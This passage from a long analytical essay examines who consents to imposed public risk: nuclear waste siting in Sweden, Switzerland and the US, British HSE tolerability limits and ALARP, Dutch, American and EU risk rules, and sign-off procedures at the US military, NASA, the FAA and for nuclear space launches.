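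A payment looks more like compensation than a bribe if the people who bear the risk receive it, if somebody with no stake in the deal judges the safety, and if the town doesn't lose everything by saying no. The Swedish companies tried to address the last condition by agreeing to support both Östhammar and Oskarshamn before SKB chose between them, with three quarters of the money going to the town that did not get the repository. Östhammar's share was about $80 million. KUNC's *In Sweden, a Tempered Approach to Nuclear Waste* (2011) reported that this money depended on approval of the repository. Neither town had much financial reason to compete for the site. The larger sum went to the town that would not bear the new risk, which is odd for compensation, but it is hard to call the arrangement a bribe.

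Payments made now can do little for people who live near the site later. The payments offered to Wolfenschiessen would have ended after forty years, long before the waste was harmless. A fund required to keep paying for monitoring and repairs would help later residents more than a sports hall would.

### From consent to campuses in the United States

After halting Yucca Mountain, the Obama administration asked a Blue Ribbon Commission what to do instead. Its 2012 report advised a "consent-based" search, in which communities volunteer, keep the power to withdraw for a time, and sign agreements they can enforce in court. The report left each host to decide how to establish its consent. It also called for a new organization solely to manage the waste. Congress has not created one, and a coalition that includes state utility regulators was still asking for it in August 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's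 *DOE public engagement on nuclear waste vital, coalition says* (2026).

The Department of Energy eventually took up the idea of consent. It gave $26 million to 13 groups of universities, nonprofits and companies to discuss storage with communities. The department described a three-stage process and said it was not yet looking for volunteers. The programme ended in March 2026. *Latest Updates from the NE-8 Program* (2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports more than 550 meetings and other events, 25 of them with tribes. By then the department had dropped the word "consent" and called the approach "collaboration-based".

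On 28 January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) also invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine uranium enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing of used fuel, reactors and data centres with a place for the waste. States had nine weeks to reply.

Reports differ on how many states were willing to take nuclear waste. Axios quoted a spokesperson who said in April that "dozens of states" had responded, but only four (Idaho, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah) had publicly offered to take high-level waste by then. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) gives a firm figure of 28 applications from 26 states. Fewer than half of those states were open to taking waste. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE’s Marla Morales talks with ANS’s Craig Piercy* (2026), Morales, the official in charge of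 spent fuel, said in an interview that 12 states had given "a version of yes".

In July the department signed memorandums with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah. BNN Bloomberg's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (2026) describes the memorandums as non-binding and notes that all five governors are Republicans. West Virginia became a contender in September after a campaign by its governor, according to the News and Sentinel's *West Virginia takes ‘significant step forward’* (2026). Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026) reports that in early December the department chose those three states to start drafting host agreements. It did not choose Idaho, which has hosted nuclear research for more than 70 years.

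### Who consents when a governor signs?

A governor is in some ways a good person to negotiate, because governors are elected and have state lawyers and engineers who can read a federal offer critically. Nothing signed so far commits a state to take any waste, so others still have time to weigh in.

At present, though, it is hard to say what the states are agreeing to. Morales said in the spring that the department preferred the word "disposition" to "disposal" because it was not looking for a deep repository site. But two officials had told Camacho (2026), for *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution*, that the aim was a permanent solution, and in August Morales said that waste disposal always had to be the "main course", with the other facilities as appetizers. Storing fuel for a few decades is a very different risk from burying it for good. The department is more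 specific about the rewards, estimating that a campus could bring up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs.

In Oklahoma it is also unclear who would live beside the campus, because the state has not chosen a location (Focal News, *Oklahoma Moves Closer to Hosting $50 Billion Nuclear Campus*, 2026). A former state energy secretary said that interested communities had "self selected", but the governor's office would not say which ones were being considered. Julia Kirt, who leads the Democrats in the state senate, does not oppose the campus but wants the safety evidence published first. In *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato* (2026), the Cherokee activist Pam Kingfisher objects to waking up to the news that the governor had volunteered the state. Much of eastern Oklahoma lies within tribal reservations, and the governor's signature does not show that the tribes agree. The governors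 of Oklahoma and Tennessee both reach their term limits in January 2027, so other people will have to live with whatever they begin.

In 1997 the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a small tribe with a reservation in Tooele County, Utah, leased land to electricity companies that wanted to store spent fuel there. Some members opposed the lease, and the state fought it for years. The companies obtained a federal licence in 2006 but could not get the other necessary approvals, and they gave up in 2012. The state now wants to host a federal nuclear campus, and its governor has pointed to a site in Tooele County. Nuclear News' *Who's in the running for DOE Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses?* (2026) reports that both the state and the county responded to the federal call. In Nevada, officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, supported the licensing process that the state opposed.

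No single body, such as a town or a state, is the right one to ask for consent in all of these cases. A small town may agree in return for little money, while a state may volunteer a town that doesn't want the waste. Canada's approach of seeking separate consent from the municipality and the First Nation avoids both problems for the recognized hosts. However, each extra veto makes a refusal more likely, as Wolfenschiessen found when its canton voted no. For a hazard that has to be near somebody, a greater chance of refusal seems acceptable while the waste is reasonably safe where it is, but less so if it is not.

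### Nuclear towns, neighbours and descendants

Eurajoki and Östhammar already had reactors when they agreed to a repository, while the Swedish municipalities that voted no had none. Critics infer that communities agree only when they depend on the industry, which would make their consent like that of a worker who takes a dangerous job because there is no other. The critics have a point, because a council whose budget relies on a reactor owner is not in a strong position to refuse that owner's next request.

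Ignace and Wolfenschiessen said yes to nuclear waste although neither has a reactor. Kari (2020) studied opinion in Eurajoki and found that neither economic dependence nor familiarity with the industry was enough to explain acceptance. Residents also cared about how the company treated the community and how the project would affect its well-being. Reactor towns also already have spent fuel nearby in pools or casks, so burying it may reduce their risk, whereas a repository can only add to the risk in a town without a reactor.

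The neighbours' complaint is harder to answer. Engelberg, a resort next to Wolfenschiessen, feared for its tourism but had no vote in Nidwalden because it lies in another canton. It asked for compensation and lodged a formal objection, which it later withdrew as part of a settlement with the developer. Extending the vote to more places would have included Engelberg, but it would also have added people with less and less at stake, until the few who live beside the tunnel had little influence on the result. Bargaining with neighbours may work better than giving all of them a vote, provided that they have some legal power to bargain with, as Engelberg did through its objection.

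Later generations cannot vote or bargain. A repository takes away some of their choices because sealed waste is difficult to recover. Leaving the waste on the surface also constrains them, because they would have to guard and repackage it for as long as it is dangerous, which a society that had collapsed or forgotten about it could not do. The fairest compromise is probably to bury the waste but keep it retrievable for a long period. This would let the next few generations reverse the decision, though it would not help people 10,000 years from now.

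The most basic objection is that these communities decided where the waste would go after other people had decided to produce it. After Nidwalden's first refusal, the canton's Socialists petitioned to postpone further discussion of final storage until Switzerland stopped producing nuclear power, but the cantonal parliament declined to take up the petition. Finding a willing town does make it easier for a country to go on producing waste, but the existing waste would need a permanent site even if every reactor closed tomorrow. The United States has more than 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and other radioactive waste, much of it still at the plants that produced it. The towns around those plants agreed, at most, to a reactor and temporary storage. Each time another community refuses a repository, those towns are left with waste that the federal government promised to take away in 1998.

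## Who decides how much risk a hazardous plant may impose on its neighbours?

Few people who live beside a refinery or a power station get a vote like the one Eurajoki's council held. In Britain and several other countries, a public authority sets the maximum yearly risk of death that neighbours should have to tolerate. A plant may operate if its risk stays below that limit and its owner takes reasonable precautions. British regulators have published much of their reasoning, so readers can trace how a political judgement became a number.

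### How Britain arrived at 1 in 10,000

In the early 1980s Britain's state electricity company applied to build a reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the reactor be built. But he thought the public had too little information to understand how regulators decided what was safe enough. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of industrial safety, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

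Layfield could only advise. One member argued in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1987) that the Secretary of State also had to weigh events since the inquiry, including large changes in oil and coal prices. The Secretary of State approved the reactor, and HSE took on the general question of how much risk such plants could impose.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gave its answer in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. A working group of HSE officials wrote it, with advice from seven outsiders, among them a psychologist, a specialist in software failures, two radiation experts and the chairman of an industrial gas company. None of them was there to represent people who live near reactors. HSE then invited public comments and published all of them. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, also examined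 the figures closely.

HSE first set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year. This was the highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE then wrote that the limit for a member of the public clearly had to be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year. This happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The factor of ten looks more like a convenient round number than the result of a calculation.

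At the other end of the scale, HSE called a risk of 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". That is roughly a person's chance of electrocution at home, and HSE judged that a risk this small doesn't change how people behave. Between the two figures a risk is "tolerable", meaning that people live with it in return for some benefit and expect the owner to keep reducing it.

Barnes wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. He also proposed that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a regulatory standard because the average depends on whether the company counts temporary staff and people who never go near radiation.

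HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to every industry. A 1999 draft had received just over 150 responses, many of them joint replies from interested parties. HSE answered to a commission whose members represented employers, workers, local authorities and the public. The figures are HSE policy, and Parliament did not enact them.

The upper limit is more lenient than it sounds. Someone who bore a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for 80 years would have about a 1 in 125 chance of dying from it. If everyone in a town of 10,000 bore that risk, about one resident would die from it each year. HSE acknowledged that its limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

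Still, the limit can rule out a plant that does a great deal of good. The corroded chlorine tank described earlier gave each person on the nearest street a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of death, or about 1 in 8,000 a year over 80 years. HSE would call that risk unacceptable even if the plant saved hundreds of lives elsewhere, and would allow it only for exceptional reasons.

### What Parliament tolerated at Canvey Island

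A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people one accident could kill, so HSE added a limit on societal risk. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

This limit comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE studied whether local industrial plants could cause a major accident in the surrounding community. The study led to safety improvements. By HSE's account, Parliament discussed the reports and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. One of HSE's advisory committees later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods, and HSE then proposed it for major industrial sites in general.

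The societal limit therefore has more democratic legitimacy than the individual limits, because elected politicians made the original judgement and could lose their seats over it. But they were judging existing plants that would have been costly to close. A limit based on what was just tolerable at Canvey may be too lenient for a new plant, and people living near other plants never had a similar debate about their own risk.

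HSE does treat new exposure more strictly when someone wants to build houses near an existing plant. It advises planning authorities against most significant housing developments where a resident's risk would be above 1 in 100,000 a year, and raises no safety objection below 1 in a million. A family that already lives there may bear ten times the risk at which HSE would advise against a new estate. HSE justifies the difference on the grounds that refusing permission for houses costs little compared with rebuilding a plant. That is a sensible use of money, but it gives existing residents the least protection, even though some may have lived there before the plant was built.

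### How ALARP decides whether to build a wall

Even below the limit, British law requires owners to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard regulators call ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a coal miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

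Suppose a tank exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, and the owner expects to use it for 30 years. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 30, or 0.3. A containment wall would remove almost all of this risk and cost £2.5 million.

British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so preventing 0.3 deaths is worth £600,000. The wall costs about four times as much. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require the owner to build it, but ALARP favours safety by multiplying the benefit by a disproportion factor. HSE suggested to the Sizewell inquiry that this factor might be 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

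| Value of preventing a death | Most the owner must spend, factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | £0.6 million | £1.2 million | £6 million |
| £10 million | £3 million | £6 million | £30 million |

At £2 million per prevented death, the law requires the owner to build the wall if the disproportion factor is 10, but not if it is 2. A risk of 1 in 100,000 lies midway between HSE's two boundaries on a logarithmic scale, so the owner and the neighbours could each argue for the factor that suits them. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly £10 million, which would require the owner to build the wall even without a disproportion factor.

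The owner does this calculation first, and inspectors may challenge it. If the dispute reaches a criminal court, the owner must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Most cases never reach court, because HSE expects owners to follow established good practice regardless of the estimated risk. For example, a dangerous machine needs a guard even if someone uses it for only a few minutes a year.

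ALARP adds up benefits across people, so it requires less spending when fewer people are at risk. If only ten people lived near the tank, the wall would prevent 0.003 expected deaths, worth £6,000. Even with a factor of 10, the owner would not have to spend more than £60,000, although each of the ten would face the same danger as before. Their main protection is the limit of 1 in 10,000, which applies however few people are at risk. HSE combined the two rules for this reason, and because a rule based only on individual limits can require very expensive precautions against unlikely events.

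Neither rule requires anyone to consider whether the plant is worth having. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, commissioned by the prime minister, Fingleton (2025) points out that ALARP does not explicitly count an activity's wider benefits to society. The plant that makes scented lamp oil at a loss could therefore satisfy ALARP by fitting good valves.

### Dutch, American and European rules

The Netherlands adopted a much stricter societal-risk line in the 1980s. It allowed a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the tolerable chance a hundred times smaller. HSE set only one point, at 50 deaths, but analysts commonly extend it to a line on which ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely.

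The difference matters for the chemical plant whose gas could kill 200 people, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. Extending the British criterion to 200 deaths gives a limit of 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the plant's risk. The Dutch line allows only 1 in 40 million, and the plant's risk is 400 times that. The engineers' estimate is the same in both countries, but the two governments gave different weight to the prospect of many people dying together. The Dutch line was a reference value, so a local council could permit a higher risk if it justified the decision publicly.

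In 1986 the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted safety goals that compare reactors with other causes of death. They had first published drafts for comment. The goals say that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1 percent to the cancer death rate in the area. The commission calculated these increases as at most about 1 in 2 million a year for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Because the goals use averages, they don't become stricter when more people live near the reactor. They are aims for the industry as a whole, and a plant does not break the law by missing them.

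The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 takes another approach. It is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976, and it covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, but not nuclear ones. The directive sets no tolerable probability of death. Instead, it gives the neighbours rights:

- Operators or authorities must keep information about the site's hazards permanently available to the public. At the most dangerous sites, everyone whom an accident could affect must also receive safety instructions at least every five years without having to ask.
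- Anyone may ask to see the safety report for such a site, although the operator can withhold confidential parts.
- The public concerned must have an early chance to comment on a new site, a significant change to an old one, or new development nearby that could increase the danger.
- The authority must take the comments into account and publish its reasons, and people can challenge a failure to consult them in court.

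These rights do much more than a published limit to meet the condition that people be informed. But the authority can listen to every objection and still approve the plant, so the neighbours have no power to refuse. A limit helps residents who lack the time or money to attend a hearing, while a hearing may reveal a danger that the engineers left out of their estimate.

### Which limits apply in 2026

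HSE's figures still apply to British industry in general, but the government is reconsidering them for nuclear power. Fingleton found that ALARP is law but the tolerability framework is only policy, which regulators developed because ministers gave them too little direction. He argued that the government should define tolerable risk, since this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear activity.

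Fingleton gives as one example the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British reactors and uses the figure of 1 in a million. Under the standard model of radiation, the risk of fatal cancer is 5 percent per sievert, so a yearly risk of 1 in a million corresponds to a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts. This dose is ONR's target for people living near a site in normal operation. A transatlantic flight delivers about four times as much. Fingleton considers the target far too cautious and blames such targets for part of the high cost of British reactors.

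However, passengers choose to fly, and HSE observed in 1992 that people expect risks imposed by others to be much smaller than those they choose. Fingleton's better argument is that companies treat the target as a requirement, although formally it only marks the point at which inspectors should stop pressing for improvements. Regulators also lowered some dose targets in 2006 because the industry's average doses had fallen, although their estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

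In March 2026 the UK government agreed to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and promised findings from an expert panel by June. It excluded HSE's boundaries for other industries from the panel's work. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR's public consultation on its revised safety principles had closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). People apparently had to comment on the principles before seeing the definition of tolerable risk that the principles were meant to follow.

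A proposed change to ALARP could matter more than any of the targets. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes Fingleton's recommendation to replace the test of whether a precaution is "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate given several aspects of the risk. The firm says it had proposed essentially the same test to the review. If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, the owner in the worked example would have to spend at most £600,000 and would not have to build the wall for the neighbours. The government has promised that its changes will not reduce protection. It planned to consult industry and trade unions about them, but did not mention consulting people who live near the plants.

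The United States is also loosening its rules. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed abolishing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle similar to ALARP. Fixed dose limits would remain, but companies that met them would no longer have to reduce doses further wherever possible.

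In the Netherlands, a planning law that took effect in 2024 dropped the societal line as a national reference value. Municipalities must instead consider how to protect people in the areas that a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach. A limit of 1 in a million a year on individual risk still applies to homes and other vulnerable buildings.

| Rule | What it sets | Who set it | Position in late 2026 |
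|---|---|---|---|
| British individual limits | 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, 1 in 1,000 for workers | HSE, after public comment | In use as policy, with nuclear power under review |
| British societal limit | 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths | HSE, from a ministerial judgement | In use as guidance for major industrial sites |
| ALARP | No fixed figure | Parliament and the courts | Law, with a change to the test proposed |
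| Dutch individual limit | 1 in a million a year | National government | Binding for vulnerable buildings |
| Dutch societal line | 1 in 10 million a year for 100 or more deaths | National government | No longer a national reference value |
| American safety goals | 0.1 percent of other risks | Five appointed commissioners | A policy aim, never a limit for a single plant |
| Seveso III | Rights to information and participation | EU governments and Parliament | Binding on member states |

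### Could the societal lines cover everyone on Earth?

For an accident that kills *N* people or more, the British line allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100*N*, and the Dutch line allows 1 in 1,000*N*². Mathematically, both lines can be extended to an accident that kills all eight billion people alive.

| Deaths in one accident | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
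| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> |

Regulators never meant the lines to extend this far. HSE wrote that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, and might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium. It was considering accidents that leave most of the country intact, with working hospitals and a government able to hold an inquiry. The Dutch line was also a tool for deciding what to build near factories.

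The results are also too small to use. At a chance of 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> a year, the average wait for such an accident would be many times the age of the universe. No operating record could confirm such a figure, and an error in the calculation could be far more likely than the accident. HSE wrote in 1992 that no one could justifiably claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for a reactor's safety software. An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years. If such a strike would kill everyone, the risk from asteroids is already thousands of times higher than the British line allows.

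The lines also disagree with each other, by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and about 80 billion at eight billion deaths. Almost all of that gap comes from the choice between *N* and *N*², which officials made with accidents of perhaps ten to a few thousand deaths in mind. The lines therefore can't be used to set a limit on the risk of human extinction. They also count only deaths, so they leave out everyone who would never be born.

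An accident that killed everyone would also kill more than 50 people, so HSE's criterion, without extrapolation, would make a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year intolerable. HSE's limit for an individual member of the public is stricter, at 1 in 10,000 a year, and if everyone would die together, each person's risk equals the chance of the event. These figures come from industrial plants. Anyone who argues that a technology with enormous benefits deserves a higher limit, including the AI companies that set their own risk tolerances, would be asking everyone on Earth to bear more risk than a British chemical works may normally impose on one household.

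### Can past behaviour show what people accept?

HSE set its limit for workers by looking at the risks workers already tolerated. The American engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed a general version of this method in his 1969 article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies through trial and error. Engineers could therefore infer from accident statistics what level of risk people find acceptable, and design new technologies to match it.

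Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on an activity or gained from it. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He also found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

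Starr's method relies on what people do, which is often a better guide than what they tell an interviewer, and it stops officials from demanding extreme safety from one industry while ignoring greater dangers in another. But accident statistics, like wages for dangerous jobs, don't show whether people had a real choice. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit. They asked a group of Oregon residents about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but its answers are hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption.

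Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that even with perfect statistics, someone must still decide how much risk people should tolerate. In her view, an expert who presents that decision as a technical finding settles a political question without the authority to do so. She would rather have experts produce several competing assessments, each with its ethical assumptions stated openly, and let the public choose among them democratically.

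The British limit is an example of what worries her. HSE compared its public limit with the risk of dying in traffic, a risk drivers impose on each other. If it had chosen lightning, which kills about 1 in 10 million people a year, the limit would have been 1,000 times stricter. No measurement could show which comparison was right, and the choice determined how much danger a family might have to live with.

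Defenders of expert regulators can reply that democracies delegate most decisions about risk. A parliament can't vote on the design of every valve, and most voters don't want to study failure rates. Voters can still control the experts if elected politicians can change the rules, if the experts publish their reasons, and if objections sometimes succeed. HSE wrote that Parliament and the public had to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks, and that the people who bear the risk should judge whether it is tolerable, with experts advising them.

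Some objections did succeed. Barnes's inquiry led to a benchmark for new nuclear stations that was ten times stricter than HSE's general limit. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain started licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, even though the historical death rate was low. HSE's governing commission had asked for the public's views, and HSE says concern about the care of children outweighed the statistics.

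This reply is convincing for many ordinary hazards, if the people at risk can really contest the decision. Leaving the decision to expert regulators is harder to defend when only well-organized groups take part, as may have happened in the consultation on HSE's 2001 framework. Publishing the regulators' reasons gives neighbours little power if they can't afford their own engineers to check them. Shrader-Frechette's competing assessments would help, but someone would have to pay for them and decide which ones deserved a hearing.

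Fingleton's proposal shows that giving the decision to politicians still leaves problems. He agrees with Shrader-Frechette that tolerability is a political judgement, but he wants ministers to make it partly so that Britain can build reactors faster and more cheaply. The same ministers promote nuclear power and are responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, so they have an interest in what is judged tolerable. The NGO members of the ONR-NGO Forum (2025), which brings campaign groups together with the regulator, complained that Fingleton's interim report claimed to have evidence but presented none. In the policy brief *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone likewise argue that the reforms rest on assumptions and play down the dangers.

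An elected government has better standing than a regulator to decide how much risk the public should bear for cheaper electricity. But 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) examines how far the reforms might reduce regulatory independence, which protects the neighbours when ministers are impatient. Ministers could set the limit openly, after a debate in Parliament like the one about Canvey Island, and leave inspectors free to decide whether a particular plant meets it. The plant's neighbours would then know whom to vote out if they thought the limit was too high, though they would still be a small minority of voters.

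## Who has to sign before the public is exposed?

HSE's limits apply to thousands of plants at once. When a single weapon, test or rocket is ready, somebody usually has to accept its remaining risk. American defence and space agencies have detailed rules about who must sign. Some of these rules require agreement from the people in danger, or from someone who is responsible for them.

### Weapons and the people who use them

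The US armed forces assess the dangers of their equipment under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition is the amended U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a matrix combines the ratings into a low, medium, serious or high risk. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", and its risk is high if the accident is likely to happen sometime in the equipment's life, serious if it is unlikely but possible, and medium if the chance is below about one in a million.

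Higher risks need more senior signatures. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a program manager may accept low and medium risks, but a serious risk must be accepted at the level of the program executive officer and a high one by the service's top acquisition official. The responsible official must sign before anyone is exposed. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users, equivalent in rank to the signatory, must also formally concur.

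*ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), an Air Force briefing, explains that the users' side needs a way to block a risk it finds unacceptable, because pilots and mechanics will bear the risk and the officials who buy the aircraft will not.

That power has limits. When engineers find a high risk in an aircraft already in service, the 2015 policy that Forbes describes requires the program manager to tell both sides within 24 hours, and flying can continue for a few days unless one of them objects. If the representative then refuses to concur, the head of each command that flies the aircraft decides whether to ground it or accept the risk, and nobody has to ask the pilots.

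A family living under the flight path has less protection than the pilots. Engineers must consider the public when they look for hazards, but the users' representative at a test comes from the command responsible for the personnel, equipment and environment at risk. The family belongs to no command, so nobody involved in the decision is responsible for refusing the risk on its behalf.

The severity scale also has no category above catastrophic, which covers any accident that could kill one person or cost $10 million. Applied literally, the matrix would make a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone on Earth a medium risk, which a program manager could accept without the users' concurrence. The Department allows tailored matrices, and no sensible official would apply the ordinary one to such a danger. But the example shows that requiring more senior signatures for greater risks protects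 people only up to the worst accident the system's designers had in mind.

### Who consents for the public at NASA

Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), when a project endangers people such as astronauts or pilots, their official spokesperson and their supervisors must formally consent on their behalf. Independent technical authorities must also agree that the engineering case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If they disagree, the decision moves up a level. One named individual, rather than a committee, is accountable for each decision.

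Under a note to the consent rule, NASA's Administrator is the official spokesperson who consents to risks to life or property "on behalf of the general public".

A 2022 NASA policy directive lets employees refuse any work that exposes them to a risk of death or serious injury they find unacceptable. Astronauts have a spokesperson. For the public, including families near the launch site, the NASA Administrator "authorizes or consents to" the exposure, despite heading the agency that wants to launch. The Administrator may delegate that power to other senior officials, including the directors of NASA's centres. No official needs to consent where following applicable standards or policy already establishes consent.

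This arrangement places responsibility on someone the public can identify. The Administrator answers to the President, and Congress can demand an explanation. But in terms of Hansson's three roles, the same official decides, gains if the mission succeeds and speaks for those in danger. If the person who authorizes a risk also consents to it on the public's behalf, the consent adds no protection.

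### Limits for people under the flight path

Private companies that launch rockets need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA relies on numerical limits, as HSE does, and names no spokesperson for the public. All licensing now falls under a single rule, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). An operator may launch only if every risk to the public meets the limits in that rule (eCFR, *Safety criteria*). The agency measures collective risk as the expected number of casualties, and individual risk as the probability that a particular person becomes a casualty (FAA, *AC 450.101-1*).

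In its 2020 rule, the FAA set the collective limit for uninvolved members of the public at 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, and the individual limit at 1 in a million. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* quotes the reasoning behind the first federal limits. The FAA held that launches should not expose the public to more than normal background risk, which it defined as the risks people voluntarily accept in daily life. That is a weak basis for limiting an imposed risk, because Starr found that people accept far more danger from activities they choose.

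The risk limit also applies to each launch separately. The government wants American launch ranges to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy*. If 1,000 flights each reached the limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of casualties would be 0.1 a year, or about one every ten years, even though no operator had exceeded the limit.

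On crewed spaceflights, the operator must explain the risks to passengers in writing, and each passenger must sign. This requirement is in the informed consent section of the FAA's rule, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*. People on the ground sign nothing, and their best chance to comment often comes during an environmental review.

In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements of 13 federal environmental and natural-resource laws for certain launch licences and permits, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). A launch site's neighbours could lose an opportunity to challenge launches as a result, even if the casualty limits stayed the same. The agency promised in *LIFTOFF* (2026) to keep the requirements that public health and safety depend on. Earthjustice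 (2026), an environmental law organization, objects that the FAA has no legal authority for such a broad waiver.

### When a nuclear launch goes to the President

Some spacecraft carry plutonium for heat and electricity, and others may carry a reactor. A rocket that explodes or falls back to Earth could expose people to radioactive material. *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), a US presidential memorandum known as NSPM-20, sets guidelines for the highest acceptable chance of an accident that would expose any member of the public to a given radiation dose.

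| Dose to any member of the public | Highest chance of such an accident |
|---|---|
| More than 25 millirem but less than 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

A dose of 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) would give a person about a 1.25 percent chance of fatal cancer, based on the standard figure of 5 percent per sievert.

The memorandum sorts government launches into three tiers, depending on the radioactive material, the possible dose and its probability. It measures the amount of material in multiples of the A2 value, a reference quantity from international transport rules.

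| Tier | Which launches it covers | Who authorizes them |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 100,000 times the A2 value | The head of the agency that sponsors the mission |
| II | More than 100,000 times the A2 value, or at least a 1 in a million chance of a 5 to 25 rem dose, or a reactor with low-enriched uranium | The head of the sponsoring agency, after an outside safety review |
| III | At least a 1 in a million chance of a dose above 25 rem, or a reactor with any other nuclear fuel | The President, or in some cases the President's science office |

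For Tiers II and III, a board drawn from up to seven departments and agencies reviews the safety analysis. It includes NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department. The board looks for gaps but does not repeat the analysis, and it cannot block a launch.

Even a Tier III launch may go ahead without the President reviewing it. For missions outside defence and intelligence, the director of the White House science office may authorize the launch unless the director thinks it advisable to ask the President. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in every tier, so a private company could expose the public to the same dose, at the same probability, as a government mission without needing the President's approval.

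Nuclear News' *OSTP memo guides space nuclear plan* (2026) mentions plans to launch a rocket with nuclear electric propulsion in 2028. NASA's Administrator, who is also the public's official spokesperson under NASA's rules, could authorize the launch if it were a NASA mission using low-enriched uranium and the estimated risk stayed below the Tier III threshold.

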